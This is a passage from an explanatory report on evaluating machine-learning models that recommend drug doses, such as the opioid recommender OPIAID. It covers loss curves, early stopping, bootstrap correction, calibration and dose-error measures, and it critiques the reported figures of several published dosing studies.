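Suppose nurses throughout the region record a pain score of 0 for patients who are asleep. A patient heavily sedated by morphine is then recorded as having no pain, and the model learns to overestimate how well large doses relieve pain. The retention set contains the same false zeros, so the model's predictions will match it well despite this error. Holding back a different year or hospital would not help if nurses scored sleeping patients the same way there.

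A wrong reference dose has the same effect, because the same rules produce it in all three portions.

Held-back records also cannot show whether a model that is accurate at the doses patients received is accurate at other doses. Maurel and colleagues measured how much accuracy can differ between the two, using simulated tacrolimus patients for whom they knew the exposure at every dose. A neural network from an earlier study, trained on single visits, had a median error of 11.9% at the dose each patient had received. At a different dose its error was 60.4%, because it had learned a response to dose that was about four times too weak. A retention set of single visits would have shown only the 11.9% error.

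The second error fell to 15.9% when the researchers gave the network patient characteristics and trained it on pairs of visits at which the same patient had received different doses. OPIAID's nearest equivalent is patients who had two similar operations and received different doses. Splitting the data by patient keeps each pair in one portion, so the developers could train the model on some pairs and use others to test whether it predicts the change in pain.

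## Using loss curves and other checks for overfitting

A flexible model that trains on the same patients for long enough will start to fit their peculiarities, such as the coincidence that three knee patients all vomited after 8 mg. This is overfitting, and developers usually look for it by comparing the model's errors on its training patients with its errors on other patients. Andersen and colleagues plan to use loss curves for this with all three of their methods in OPIAID, but a loss curve requires a model that learns in rounds, and the rule-based calculation does not learn from data.

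### Making and reading a loss curve

The loss measures how wrong a model's predictions are, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. For a pain score, developers often use the squared error, so predicting 4 for a patient who reports 6 gives a loss of (6 − 4)² = 4. For a yes-or-no event such as vomiting, they often use −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. If the model predicts vomiting with 80% probability, the loss is 0.22 if the patient vomits and 1.61 if not.

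A neural network trains in rounds called epochs. In each epoch, it processes data from all the training patients and adjusts its internal weights to reduce the loss. Gradient boosting adds a small decision tree in each round. After every round, the developers plot the average loss for the training patients and for a held-out group. The figures below are invented.

| Round | Training loss | Held-out loss | Gap |
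|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.29 |

The training loss falls throughout, but the held-out loss rises after round three. Training in rounds four and five makes the model's predictions worse for new patients, so it should stop at round three. The gap between the two losses is a poorer guide to when to stop, because it also widens in rounds two and three, while predictions for new patients are still improving.

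Developers can't know at round three that the next two rounds will be worse, so they save the model after every round, continue until the held-out loss has failed to improve for a set number of rounds, and then go back to the best saved version. This is called early stopping. In *AI-WAR*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict warfarin doses for at most 100 epochs, stopping after ten epochs without a significant fall in loss. Waiting is sensible because the held-out loss also varies by chance, and a difference as small as 0.49 versus 0.51 might disappear with other patients.

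Using the test patients to decide when to stop training makes the model look more accurate than it is, as Maurel and colleagues acknowledged of their tacrolimus work. *Continuous blood glucose monitoring prediction for diabetes using evolving neural network* describes another case, in which the developers stopped training when the error on the test set began to rise. OPIAID's developers could avoid this problem by setting aside a tenth of the training portion, about 71,600 operations, and using it only to decide when to stop.

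### Other shapes and what they suggest

If the training and validation losses both level off at a high value, the model is underfitting, as Wang explains in *Learning Curves*, a lesson from Imperial College London. Developers can judge whether the value is high by comparing it with the loss from predicting the average pain score for everyone. A more flexible model may help if the current one is too simple, but not if pain depends mainly on factors missing from the record. If both losses are still falling when training ends, the developers stopped too soon. According to Hugging Face's course documentation, a very jagged curve suggests that training is adjusting the model too much at each step.

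*A hybrid ML-PBPK digital twin framework for clinically interpretable readmission risk* reports that the held-out ROC AUC of a gradient boosting model for patients with diabetes stopped improving after about 50 rounds, while the training ROC AUC kept rising until early stopping ended the run. The later trees apparently did little harm, but a model with only the first 50 would be simpler and about as accurate.

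A held-out loss slightly below the training loss is often harmless, because many networks use dropout, which randomly switches off some units during training and so raises the training loss. A much lower held-out loss needs an explanation. The held-out patients may be much easier to predict, for example because most of them had minor operations, information about them may have leaked into training, or the two losses may measure different things. *AI-driven integration of Framingham Heart Study data with machine learning* reports a held-out loss of 0.19 against a training loss of 0.36 to 0.42 and interprets this as good generalisation. If the outcome was coded as 0 or 1, predicting 0.5 for everyone would give a squared error of 0.25. A training error of 0.36 would then be worse than having no model, so the training figure probably included something else, such as a penalty term.

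A training loss curve alone cannot show whether a model is overfitting. Lan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Increased propofol consumption with later anesthesia start times in sedated gastrointestinal endoscopy*, published training loss curves for networks that predicted propofol doses from the records of 146 patients. The network for the first dose had eight inputs and layers of 64 and 32 units, which gave it about 2,700 adjustable weights for 117 training patients, so the risk of overfitting was high. The researchers used dropout, a penalty on large weights and early stopping, but a linear regression still had a lower RMSE for the first dose (21.6 mg against 24.1 mg), while the network did better for the maintenance rate.

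Neither comparison is fully reliable. The R² values for the regressions match those of the original fitted equations, so they may come from the patients used to fit them. The paper also describes only a training group and a test group, but it bases early stopping on a "validation set". If that was the test group, the network's scores are too high as well.

### Models that do not train in rounds

Among OPIAID's eight types of model, loss curves are most informative for the neural network and extreme gradient boosting. Software often fits logistic regression and support vector machines in repeated steps too, but in their standard forms the steps approach a single best solution, so the curve mainly shows whether the fitting has finished. Nearest neighbours, single decision trees, random forests and naïve Bayes are not fitted in comparable steps.

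For these models, developers can plot the error against a setting that controls complexity. In a nearest-neighbour model, the setting is the number of similar patients whose outcomes the model averages. With one neighbour, the model predicts that one patient's outcome, including any effect of chance. With all 716,000 operations as neighbours, it predicts the same average for everyone. The held-out error should be lowest between these extremes. The setting could be the maximum depth for a decision tree and the number of variables for naïve Bayes.

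Adding trees to a random forest mostly makes its predictions steadier, so tree depth is a more useful setting to plot. The forest's training error is almost always low, but developers can test the forest on each patient using only the trees trained without that patient, because each tree normally trains on a random resample that leaves out about 37% of the patients.

*Developing a machine learning-based predictive model for levothyroxine dosage estimation* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2025) reports both training and test scores for 15 models that predict doses of levothyroxine, a drug that replaces missing thyroid hormone. The study used data from 1,864 patients at a Vietnamese hospital whose symptoms had resolved and whose hormone tests had returned to normal, so the models were predicting doses that had worked. It assigned 80% of the patients to training and 20% to testing. The table shows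 five of the models.

| Model | Training R² | Test R² | Training error (mcg) | Test error (mcg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 76.2% | 74.5% | 13.5 | 13.6 |
| Single decision tree | 100% | 71.9% | 7.3 | 10.1 |
| Random forest | 98.1% | 85.4% | 6.6 | 9.6 |
| Extra trees (a more randomised forest) | 100% | 87.4% | 5.4 | 9.4 |
| Support vector regression | 43.6% | 45.7% | 7.8 | 10.3 |

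Judged by R², the single tree overfits badly and does worse than linear regression on the test patients. Extra trees also has a large gap between training and test R², almost 13 percentage points, but it has the best test score. Choosing the model with the smallest gap would have meant choosing a less accurate one. Support vector regression has almost no gap because its R² is low in both groups, which suggests underfitting.

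However, the size of the gaps is doubtful. An R² of 100% means every prediction was exactly right, which is impossible with an average training error of 5.4 mcg. One measure may have been calculated before the models were tuned and the other after. It is also unclear whether extra trees or the random forest performed better, because the difference in their average errors was not statistically significant (p = 0.63).

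Methods that limit complexity are known as regularisation. A common one adds a penalty to the loss during training:

training objective = average loss + λ × Σ (weight²)

A larger λ pushes the model's weights towards zero, so the model responds less to each patient characteristic. The model overfits if λ is too small and underfits if it is too large. Efthimiou and colleagues describe the aim as a model that is as complex as it should be and no more. Developers can find a suitable value by plotting held-out error against λ, as they would for tree depth.

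### Whether more patients would help

Wang warns that "learning curve" can mean either the loss curve or a plot of error against the number of training patients. OPIAID's developers could make the second kind by training the same type of model on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and all 716,000 operations, and testing each version on the same held-out patients.

A model trained on few patients can usually fit its training data closely but does badly on other patients. As the number of training patients grows, the training error tends to rise and the held-out error to fall. If the two errors have met and levelled off, more patients of the same kind will add little, and the developers need better variables or a more flexible model. If the held-out error is still falling, more patients should help.

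Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026) published such a curve in *Prediction of total iodine dose of I-131 therapy for Graves' hyperthyroidism*. Their random forest, developed on 633 patients, predicts doses of radioactive iodine, a treatment for an overactive thyroid. The training R² stayed high at every sample size, as expected for a random forest, but the validation R² was still rising at the largest size, so more patients would probably have improved the model.

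OPIAID may already have enough data to predict moderate pain, but not enough to predict slow breathing. An event that follows 1 in 1,000 operations would occur only about 716 times in the training data, and far fewer times among frail patients. The developers would need a separate learning curve for each outcome, because a curve for the combined loss would mostly reflect the common outcomes.

### Correcting a score with the bootstrap

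A model's apparent performance is its score on the same patients who trained it. Efthimiou and colleagues define optimism as the difference between this score and the model's true performance in the population of interest. The bootstrap estimates optimism without setting any patients aside:

1. Build the model on all the patients and calculate its apparent score.
2. Draw a resample of the same size at random from these patients, allowing the same patient to appear more than once.
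3. Repeat every modelling step on the resample, including the choice of variables and settings.
4. Score the new model on the resample and on the original data, and subtract the second score from the first.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several hundred times and average the differences.
6. Subtract this average from the apparent score.

Suppose the apparent ROC AUC is 0.80. The model from one resample scores 0.82 on that resample and 0.77 on the original data, a difference of 0.05. Another scores 0.81 and 0.78, a difference of 0.03. If the difference averages 0.04 over 500 resamples, the corrected ROC AUC is 0.80 − 0.04 = 0.76.

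Developers are most likely to leave out part of step 3. *Prediction of pulmonary infection during chemotherapy in non-small cell lung cancer* describes a thorough version, in which the researchers repeated the screening and selection of variables in each of 1,000 resamples. They also recorded how often each variable was selected, which shows whether a different sample would have produced a different model. *Development and internal validation of a predictive model for intrapartum hypertension*, based on 200 women, reports an apparent ROC AUC of 0.832, an average optimism of 0.017 and a corrected value of 0.815. Its list of steps mentions refitting the model in each resample, but not repeating the selection of variables. Since that selection removed only one of six candidates, repeating it would probably have changed little, but with 50 candidates, failing to repeat it could leave much of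 the optimism undetected.

The correction can also fail for models that memorise their training data. If an outcome affects half of all patients and no variable predicts it, a nearest-neighbour model with one neighbour is still right for every patient in its own resample, which contains about 63% of the original patients. On the original data, it is right for those 63% and for half of the rest, or about 82%. The estimated optimism is therefore 18 percentage points and the corrected accuracy is 82%, although the model would be right for only half of new patients. Scoring each model only on patients outside its resample avoids this error.

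Resampling one hospital's patients also cannot predict how a model will perform at another. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Initial Vancomycin Dosing in Hospitalized Patients Using Machine Learning Approach*, developed four models on 415 patients to predict whether a starting dose would give the right drug exposure. Their best model's ROC AUC fell from 0.832 to 0.720 among 268 patients at a second hospital, and the other three also did worse there. The abstract reports the first hospital's scores as training results for three models and a test result for the fourth, while the methods describe averages over 50 random test groups. If the scores came from training data, the fall could be ordinary overfitting, but if they came from proper tests, it would point to differences between the hospitals, such as the poorer average kidney function at the second. Loss curves from the first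 hospital could not have revealed those differences.

### Why a clean loss curve does not establish safety

Squared error penalizes a dose that is 5 mg too high and one that is 5 mg too low equally. With morphine, a nurse can give another 5 mg to a patient who is still in pain but cannot remove the extra 5 mg from a patient who is breathing too slowly.

In the warfarin study, the loss converged in all ten training runs of the final type of network. Li, Xu and colleagues then tested the networks on 1,741 dosing decisions for 200 other patients and kept the one that did best. Its dose was within 20% of the prescribed dose in 80.3% of cases, and was more often too high (11.9%) than too low (7.8%). An earlier network's dose was too high in 27.9% of cases and too low in 5.5%. The researchers consider overdosing the greater danger in their patients, but their loss function weighted both errors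 equally.

Developers can change this with an asymmetric loss. *Dissatisfaction-considered waiting time prediction for outpatients with interpretable machine learning* uses one because patients mind waiting longer than predicted more than they mind being called early. Applied to doses, with e as the predicted dose minus the reference dose, the loss would be

2αe² if the dose is too high, and 2(1 − α)e² if it is too low.

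With α = 0.5, this loss is ordinary squared error. With α = 0.75, a dose 5 mg too high has a loss of 37.5 and a dose 5 mg too low has a loss of 12.5. *Improving safety of the continual reassessment method via a modified allocation rule* applies the same idea to trials that search for a suitable dose of a new drug. If the target is a 30% risk of toxicity, its rule can select a dose with an estimated risk of 20% over one with 40%, although both are equally far from the target.

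An asymmetric loss would suit OPIAID less well, because its models predict pain and ORADEs and the algorithm derives the dose from those predictions. Penalising underestimates of ORADEs more heavily would deliberately bias the predicted severity upward. The utility formula already weights ORADEs by how much they matter, so the same concern would count twice. It would be clearer to train the models for accuracy, express that concern in the weights, and report separately how often the recommended dose is too high.

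Even a well-chosen loss cannot correct errors that the training and held-out records share. As in the earlier example, a model could learn from confounded records that morphine increases pain, and its loss could still fall smoothly on both sets of records.

The radioiodine study has a similar problem with its reference dose. The hospital calculates each dose by multiplying a chosen amount per gram by the weight of the thyroid and dividing by the gland's iodine uptake. All three are among the model's six inputs, although the amount per gram appears only as "small" or "large". The R² was 0.838 in 342 later patients, but Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this accuracy partly reflects how well the model reproduces the clinicians' decisions. They also included only patients whose overactive thyroid had been brought under control, and they counted an underactive thyroid as success. A dose large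 enough to leave a patient dependent on replacement hormone therefore counted as correct in both the development and the validation data. The researchers hope the model will reduce the number of such patients, but a model could have a perfect loss curve while reproducing every one of those doses.

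## Measuring error with accuracy, AUC, RMSE and calibration

A loss curve helps developers decide when to stop training, but a clinician cannot use it to see how far the finished model's predictions are from the truth. Andersen and colleagues plan to measure this by accuracy and AUC where a model predicts a class, such as vomiting or no vomiting, and by RMSE where it predicts a number. They also warn in their preprint that accuracy, AUC and a related score called F1 are not enough to evaluate OPIAID, which needs custom measures that reflect the balance between pain and ORADEs, but they do not define any. The standard measures are still useful for testing the separate predictions of pain and ORADEs, provided the developers match each measure to the type of output.

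| Measure | Output it can judge | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A class, such as vomiting or no vomiting | Which kind of mistake the model makes |
| ROC AUC | The predicted risk of an event | Whether the risks are too high or too low |
| RMSE | A dose, drug level or pain score | The direction of the errors |
| Mean absolute error | A dose, drug level or pain score | The direction, and whether a few errors are very large |
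| Bias | A dose, drug level or pain score | Errors that cancel each other out |
| Calibration | A risk, dose, drug level or pain score | How well the model tells patients apart |

AUC has two meanings in drug dosing. In pharmacology, it is the area under a graph of a drug's concentration in the blood over time, which measures the patient's total exposure to the drug. In model evaluation, it is ROC AUC, the area under a graph of the share of events a model detects against its rate of false alarms. The vancomycin study by Lee, Kim and colleagues involved both, using ROC AUC to score predictions of exposure. The units usually show which is meant. Exposure is a concentration multiplied by a time, such as mg·h/L, while ROC AUC has no unit and normally lies between 0.5 and 1.

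### Predicting whether an event will happen

Accuracy is the share of patients whom a model classifies correctly. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* (2026) warns that it can be highly misleading when an event is rare. Suppose slow breathing occurs in 100 out of 10,000 patients. A model that never predicts it is right about the other 9,900, so it is 99% accurate even though it misses every event. Another model flags 580 patients, including 80 of the 100 who have the event. Its 500 false alarms and 20 missed events reduce its accuracy to 94.8%, so a developer who chose by accuracy would pick the first model.

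ROC AUC avoids this mistake. The model that never predicts slow breathing gives every patient the same risk, so it cannot rank them and scores only 0.5. But ROC AUC depends only on the ranking, so dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave it unchanged, as Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*.

Such an error can change a dosing model's recommendation. If the model halved every ORADE severity it predicted, patients would still be ranked in the same order. But for the made-up patient in the earlier table, the utilities at 5, 10 and 15 mg would become −6.5, −5 and −4.5 with equal weights, and the algorithm would recommend 15 mg instead of 10 mg.

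ROC AUC also measures how well a model ranks different patients, whereas a recommender has to compare different doses for the same patient. A model that predicted pain from the type of surgery alone might rank patients quite well, but it would predict the same pain after 5 mg as after 15 mg, so it could not help choose between those doses.

### Checking that predicted risks match what happens

A model is well calibrated if, among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20% have the event. Researchers check this with a calibration plot of observed frequency against predicted risk, where perfect calibration gives a diagonal line. Two numbers help summarise the plot. The ratio of observed to expected events shows whether predictions are too low or too high on average, and the calibration slope shows whether they are too spread out (below 1) or too close together (above 1).

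Both numbers are necessary. For example, in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) tested a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack on 38,642 patients. The number of deaths was only 1% higher than predicted, but the slope was 0.72 because the model overestimated risk for patients whose predicted risk was above 20%. Sorting the patients into ten equal groups would have hidden most of this, since nine of the groups fell below 20%. Riley and colleagues therefore recommend a smooth curve through the individual patients' data.

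They add that the error might not matter in practice, because doctors would treat a patient with a 30% risk of death much like one with a 50% risk. Such errors matter more in a dosing model, because an error at any one dose can change the recommendation.

Researchers often skip checking calibration. *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients*, a systematic review, found that 82% of external validation articles reported a measure of discrimination, such as ROC AUC, but only 18% assessed calibration. Four articles (5%) included a calibration plot.

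A well-calibrated model can also be useless. If 30% of patients vomit, a model that gives everyone a 30% risk is perfectly calibrated on average but cannot identify which patients are more likely to vomit.

### Which measures the Van Calster guidance recommends

Van Calster and colleagues' guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), assesses 32 measures for models that predict a yes-or-no event, using two criteria. First, a measure should be "proper", meaning that, on average, no set of predictions can score better than the true probabilities. Second, it should either measure purely statistical performance or properly account for the harm that different mistakes cause, without mixing the two. Seventeen measures met both criteria, and only F1 met neither.

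Accuracy is not a proper measure at most thresholds that matter in medicine. The guidance gives the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women, 434 had a malignant tumour, 23% more than the model predicted. The researchers then recalibrated the model, adjusting its risks to fit the observed frequencies. This brought the risks closer to the truth, but accuracy fell from 79.4% to 69.1% under a rule that recommends more extensive surgery when the risk is at least 10%.

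Recalibration moved another 13 women with cancer and 105 women with benign tumours above the 10% threshold. This made a net 92 more mistakes, so accuracy fell. But a 10% threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessarily extensive operations for each cancer treated properly. At that rate, 13 cancers justify up to 117 such operations, more than the 105 it added, so the recalibrated model was slightly better.

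F1 combines the share of events that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. It does not directly count patients whom the model correctly leaves unflagged, so a model can score higher by flagging too many patients. If half of all patients have moderate pain, predicting it for everyone gives an F1 of 0.67. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) found this problem on one test, where the three language models with the highest F1 scored lowest on a stricter pairwise measure. They scored 4.5 to 5.9%, while random guessing would score 25%.

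The guidance recommends four items for every report:

- ROC AUC
- a smoothed calibration plot
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit
- a plot of the predicted risks, drawn separately for patients who had the event and those who did not

It advises against accuracy, F1 and several similar scores. Researchers can still report sensitivity with specificity, or positive predictive value with negative predictive value, as descriptive measures alongside the four main items.

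Its support for ROC AUC is more controversial when events are rare. Some researchers prefer the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots the share of alarms that are correct against the share of events caught. They argue that ROC AUC can be high even when most alarms are false. In the slow-breathing example, only 80 of the 580 alarms, or 14%, were correct. Van Calster and colleagues reply that ROC AUC measures ranking and was never meant to show whether the false alarms are acceptable, and that the alternative largely ignores patients who have no event. Their argument is convincing, but nurses would still want to know what share of alarms are correct, so developers should report that as well.

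#### Net benefit, and why it does not settle the choice of dose

Net benefit takes account of how much worse one mistake is than another. If t is the risk at which clinicians would act, then

net benefit = (true alarms − false alarms × t / (1 − t)) / number of patients

Suppose a recovery unit would watch patients more closely if their risk of slow breathing were at least 5%. The unit is then willing to watch 19 patients unnecessarily for each one who needs it, so a false alarm counts 1/19 as much as a true one. If the model raises its 580 alarms for the patients at or above this threshold, its net benefit is (80 − 500/19) / 10,000, equivalent to catching about 54 events per 10,000 patients with no false alarms. Watching nobody has a net benefit of zero, and watching everybody has one of −421 per 10,000, so the model is better than either policy, although it was less accurate than the model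 that never raised an alarm. A decision curve shows net benefit over a range of plausible thresholds.

Net benefit works for a decision such as whether to monitor a patient, but a dose is a choice among many options. *The continuous net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to a series of decisions based on the same risk, such as lifestyle advice at one level of heart-disease risk and statins at a higher one. It weights each threshold by how much is at stake. The paper also shows that using the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted risks and outcomes, is equivalent to giving most weight to thresholds near 50%, where few medical decisions are made.

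Even the extended version starts from one risk per patient, but a patient's risk of vomiting depends on the dose the algorithm recommends. Van Calster and colleagues also state that their guidance does not cover prediction under hypothetical treatments. *Corticosteroids in septic shock* (2026) suggests assessing discrimination and calibration when a model predicts outcomes, and estimating the policy's value when a system learns to choose treatments. OPIAID's developers could therefore apply the four recommended items to predictions of events such as vomiting, and use simulated patients or reweighted records to estimate the utility of the recommended doses.

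### Measuring errors in a dose

ROC AUC measures discrimination, which Riley and colleagues define as separating patients who have an event from those who do not, so it does not apply to a dose in milligrams. The usual measures of dose error use the difference between the model's dose and the reference dose, so they are only as reliable as that reference. Suppose the differences for five patients are 0, 1, −1, 2 and −6 mg, where a minus sign means the model's dose was too low.

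- RMSE = √((0 + 1 + 1 + 4 + 36) / 5) = √8.4 = 2.90 mg
- Mean absolute error = (0 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 6) / 5 = 2.0 mg
- Bias = (0 + 1 − 1 + 2 − 6) / 5 = −0.8 mg

The last patient contributes 36 of the 42 squared milligrams of total squared error, so the RMSE mostly reflects that one error.

| Errors (mg) | RMSE | Mean absolute error | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, −1, 2, −6 | 2.90 | 2.0 | −0.8 |
| 0, −1, 1, −2, 6 | 2.90 | 2.0 | +0.8 |
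| −2, −2, −2, −2, −2 | 2.00 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| 6, −6, 6, −6, 0 | 5.37 | 4.8 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same RMSE and mean absolute error, but one patient in the second row receives 6 mg too much morphine and may breathe too slowly. The third row has the same mean absolute error but no large misses. The developers could correct its errors by adding 2 mg to every dose. In the fourth row, the bias is zero although four of the five doses are badly wrong.

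In real studies too, a model with low bias can still make large individual errors. *Population pharmacokinetics of piperacillin based on multicenter data* (2026) describes a model that predicts levels of the antibiotic in critically ill women. Before the model used any blood measurements from the patient, its median error was within 5.2% of zero, but its median absolute error was as high as about 33%. At 33%, half of the predictions are off by about a third or more.

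#### Tolerance, direction and cost

A clinician will probably find it more useful to know how many doses were close enough. Tran and colleagues' smallest relevant difference in dose, about 2 mg for a 70 kg patient, could serve as the tolerance. In each of the first two rows of the table, four of the five doses are within 2 mg. Developers should then count the remaining errors by direction. The remaining dose is too low in the first row and too high in the second.

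A fixed tolerance treats a 2 mg error the same in a 5 mg dose as in a 20 mg dose. A percentage tolerance avoids this, and researchers who predict drug levels often report the share of predictions within 20% or 30% of the measured value. Umpierrez, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) include both in *preDose*, a software package for testing dosing models.

There is no agreed pass mark for prediction error. *External Evaluation of Vancomycin Population Pharmacokinetic Models at Two Clinical Centers* accepts a model if, among other conditions, more than 50% of its predictions are within 30% of the measured value. *External Evaluation of Population Pharmacokinetic Models of Cabotegravir*, an HIV drug, notes that no guideline exists and gives 70 to 80% as a common minimum for the same measure. A model with 60% of its predictions within 30% could therefore pass in one study and fail in another. Developers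 should choose the limit before they see the results and justify it by what a larger error would do to a patient.

*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications to Pharmacokinetic Modeling and Dose Prediction*, a review of antibiotic studies, found inconsistent names, abbreviations and formulas for these measures. MAPE, for instance, means mean absolute percentage error in *preDose*, median absolute prediction error in the vancomycin study and mean absolute prediction error in the Van Calster guidance. A report should therefore give the formula for each measure it uses.

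Developers can also use an asymmetric loss to score the finished model. If the penalty for each milligram too much is three times the penalty for each milligram too little, the average penalty is 3.2 per patient in the first row of the table and 4.8 in the second, even though the two models have the same RMSE and mean absolute error. The three-to-one ratio is invented, and a fixed penalty per milligram is too simple for opioids, because an extra 2 mg may be harmless to a robust patient and dangerous to a frail one.

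#### Limits of agreement, calibration and subgroups

Limits of agreement mark the range that should contain about 95% of the differences between two doses. They are the bias plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations of the differences. For the five patients in the first row, the standard deviation is 3.11 mg, so the limits are −6.9 and 5.3 mg. Five patients are far too few for a reliable range, and the formula assumes that the differences roughly follow a bell curve. With enough patients, a clinician can use the limits to see how large an error to expect in either direction.

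Calibration also applies to doses. Suppose that when a model recommends 6 mg of morphine, the average reference dose is 9 mg, and when it recommends 18 mg, the average is 15 mg. If it makes both recommendations equally often, the bias is zero. But the calibration slope is only (15 − 9) / (18 − 6) = 0.5, because the model exaggerates the differences between patients, recommending too little for those who need little and too much for those who need a lot.

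*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* lists a minimum set of measures for predicted numbers: R², the difference between the average predicted and observed values, the calibration slope with a curve, and the variance of the errors. *Prediction of adherence to treatment with statins and anti-platelet drugs* (2026) is a good example of fuller reporting. For its model of how consistently patients take statins, it gives an R² of 0.67, a slope of 1.06 and a mean absolute error 51.3% lower than the error from predicting the average for everyone. Of the predictions, 70% were off by no more than 16 percentage points.

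All these measures can look good even when the model predicts poorly for a small group of patients. If the mean absolute error is 1.5 mg for 90% of patients and 5 mg for the other 10%, who are frail, the overall error is 1.85 mg. Riley and colleagues recommend checking performance in important subgroups. For an opioid model, these would include older patients, patients with chronic pain and the patients at each hospital. Confidence intervals would show which subgroups have too few patients for a firm result.

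### A heparin model with errors as wide as the target range

Heparin prevents blood clots, but too much of it causes bleeding. Doctors check its effect by measuring how many seconds a blood sample takes to clot. *Predicting Therapeutic Response to Unfractionated Heparin Therapy* (Abdel-Hafez, Scott and colleagues, 2022) describes models that predict this clotting time within 12 hours of a given dose. The researchers trained the models on records from four hospitals in Queensland, Australia, and tested them on 236 records from a fifth. The models do not recommend a dose, and the researchers say that doing so would need further work.

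The best model had an RMSE of 31.35 seconds in internal validation and 30.52 seconds at the fifth hospital. Its accuracy carried over well but was not high in either setting. The target range of 70 to 100 seconds was slightly narrower than the RMSE. If the errors follow a bell curve, only about 37% of patients with a predicted time of 85 seconds, the middle of the range, would be within it.

The internal R² of 0.355 implies that predicting the average clotting time for every patient would have given an RMSE of about 39 seconds. Ordinary linear regression reached 33.8 seconds, and combining four gradient boosting models reduced that error by only 7%. The researchers also replaced all clotting times above 150 seconds with 150. If a patient's blood took 200 seconds to clot, a prediction of 150 would count as exactly right, so the RMSE understates the errors for patients in the greatest danger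 of bleeding.

A separate model classified the clotting times as below, within or above the target range. Its accuracy was 59.9% in the internal test and 56.8% at the fifth hospital, and its ROC AUC, averaged over the three classes, was 0.735 and 0.724, respectively. In the internal test, it correctly identified 88% of the low results and 51% of the high ones, but only 9.8% of those within the range. At the fifth hospital, it correctly identified 7.8% of the results within the range.

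Abdel-Hafez and colleagues report that about 23% of their patients reached the target range. Together with the accuracy for each class, this implies that about half of the results were low, so a model that always predicted "low" would have been right about half the time. They attribute the poor result for the target-range class to its small size and argue that a warning of under- or overdosing is still valuable. That is a fair argument for using the model as an alarm, but a doctor choosing a dose wants one that will bring the patient into the target range, and the model is worst at recognising that result.

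### A fertility-drug model whose published errors do not fit together

In fertility treatment, women inject follicle-stimulating hormone (FSH) so that several eggs mature at once. Too low a dose yields few eggs, and too high a dose can overstimulate the ovaries, which may be dangerous. *Development and externally validated prediction model of individualization of FSH starting dose* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a linear regression that predicts the starting dose from a woman's age, body mass index, two hormone levels and number of visible follicles. The researchers built the model from 938 treatment cycles at a hospital in Zhengzhou, China, and tested it on 400 other cycles from the same hospital and 1,109 from a hospital in another province.

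The reference dose was the one the doctors had given. The test included only cycles that produced 8 to 15 eggs and in which the average dose stayed within 75 international units (IU) of the starting dose. This is a sensible way to find doses that worked, but it leaves out the women who responded badly, so the test cannot show whether the model would have chosen a better dose for them.

The published measures of error contradict one another. For any set of predictions,

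RMSE² = bias² + (standard deviation of the differences)²

apart from a negligible correction for sample size. The RMSE therefore cannot be much smaller than the standard deviation. R² gives a second check, because it implies a certain error when the spread of the actual doses is known (51 IU at the first hospital and 55 IU at the second).

| | Same hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.543 | 0.443 |
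| Reported RMSE (IU) | 12.19 in the text, 14.67 in the results table | 31.75 |
| Reported standard deviation of differences (IU) | 33.07 | 38.28 |
| RMSE implied by the bias and standard deviation (IU) | 33.1 | 38.3 |
| RMSE implied by R² (IU) | about 34 | about 41 |

The text's figure of 12.19 is the same as the RMSE for the training data, so it is probably a copying error. But even an RMSE of 14.67 is less than half of what the other results imply, and would require an R² of about 0.92. Since the standard deviations and R² values are roughly consistent, the reported RMSEs are most likely to be wrong.

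The correction changes the conclusion about how well the model performs at another hospital. The reported RMSEs imply that the error more than doubled at the second hospital, but the standard deviations imply that it rose by only about 16%, from 33 to 38 IU. The model was also much less accurate at its own hospital than the paper suggests.

Fan and colleagues report limits of agreement of −69.7 to 68.5 IU at the first hospital and −80.0 to 77.1 IU at the second, and describe the agreement as good. The average dose at the first hospital was 163 IU, so the model's dose could differ from the doctor's by more than 40% of that average in either direction and still be within the limits. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many eggs a woman would gain or lose and on her risk of overstimulation. Comparing the doses doesn't measure either.

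They also used a paired t-test to compare the predicted and actual doses. The p-values were 0.790 and 0.440, which they take as a sign that the predictions are close to clinical decisions. But the test only checks whether the average difference is zero. If a model's predictions were 50 IU too high for half of the women and 50 IU too low for the other half, the average difference would be zero and the p-value would be 1, even though every dose was wrong.

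Larger errors can even make a reassuring result more likely. The test divides the average difference by its standard error, which grows with the spread of the differences, so a less precise model with the same bias has a higher p-value. A small sample also raises the p-value. Van Calster and colleagues similarly warn that researchers sometimes misuse statistical tests of calibration to claim good calibration because the result was not significant. To show agreement, Fan and colleagues could have set a tolerance in advance, such as 25 IU, and reported how many predictions were within it.

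Another problem is that the printed formula omits the logarithm the researchers applied to one of the hormone levels, anti-Müllerian hormone, before fitting the model. For a woman with average values for the training group, the printed formula gives a dose of about 38 IU, whereas the actual average was 158 IU. With the natural logarithm restored, it gives about 150 IU. Anyone who plans to use a published dosing formula can find this kind of mistake in a few minutes by entering the average patient's values and comparing the result with the average dose.

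## Testing the finished model on new patients without changing their care

In silent running, the model makes recommendations for new patients, but nobody treating them sees its output. This tests whether the model can work with whatever the record contains at that moment in the operating theatre. Old records can't test this because, by the time developers extract them, hospital staff have filled gaps, corrected codes and entered late results.

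### Running the model in the background

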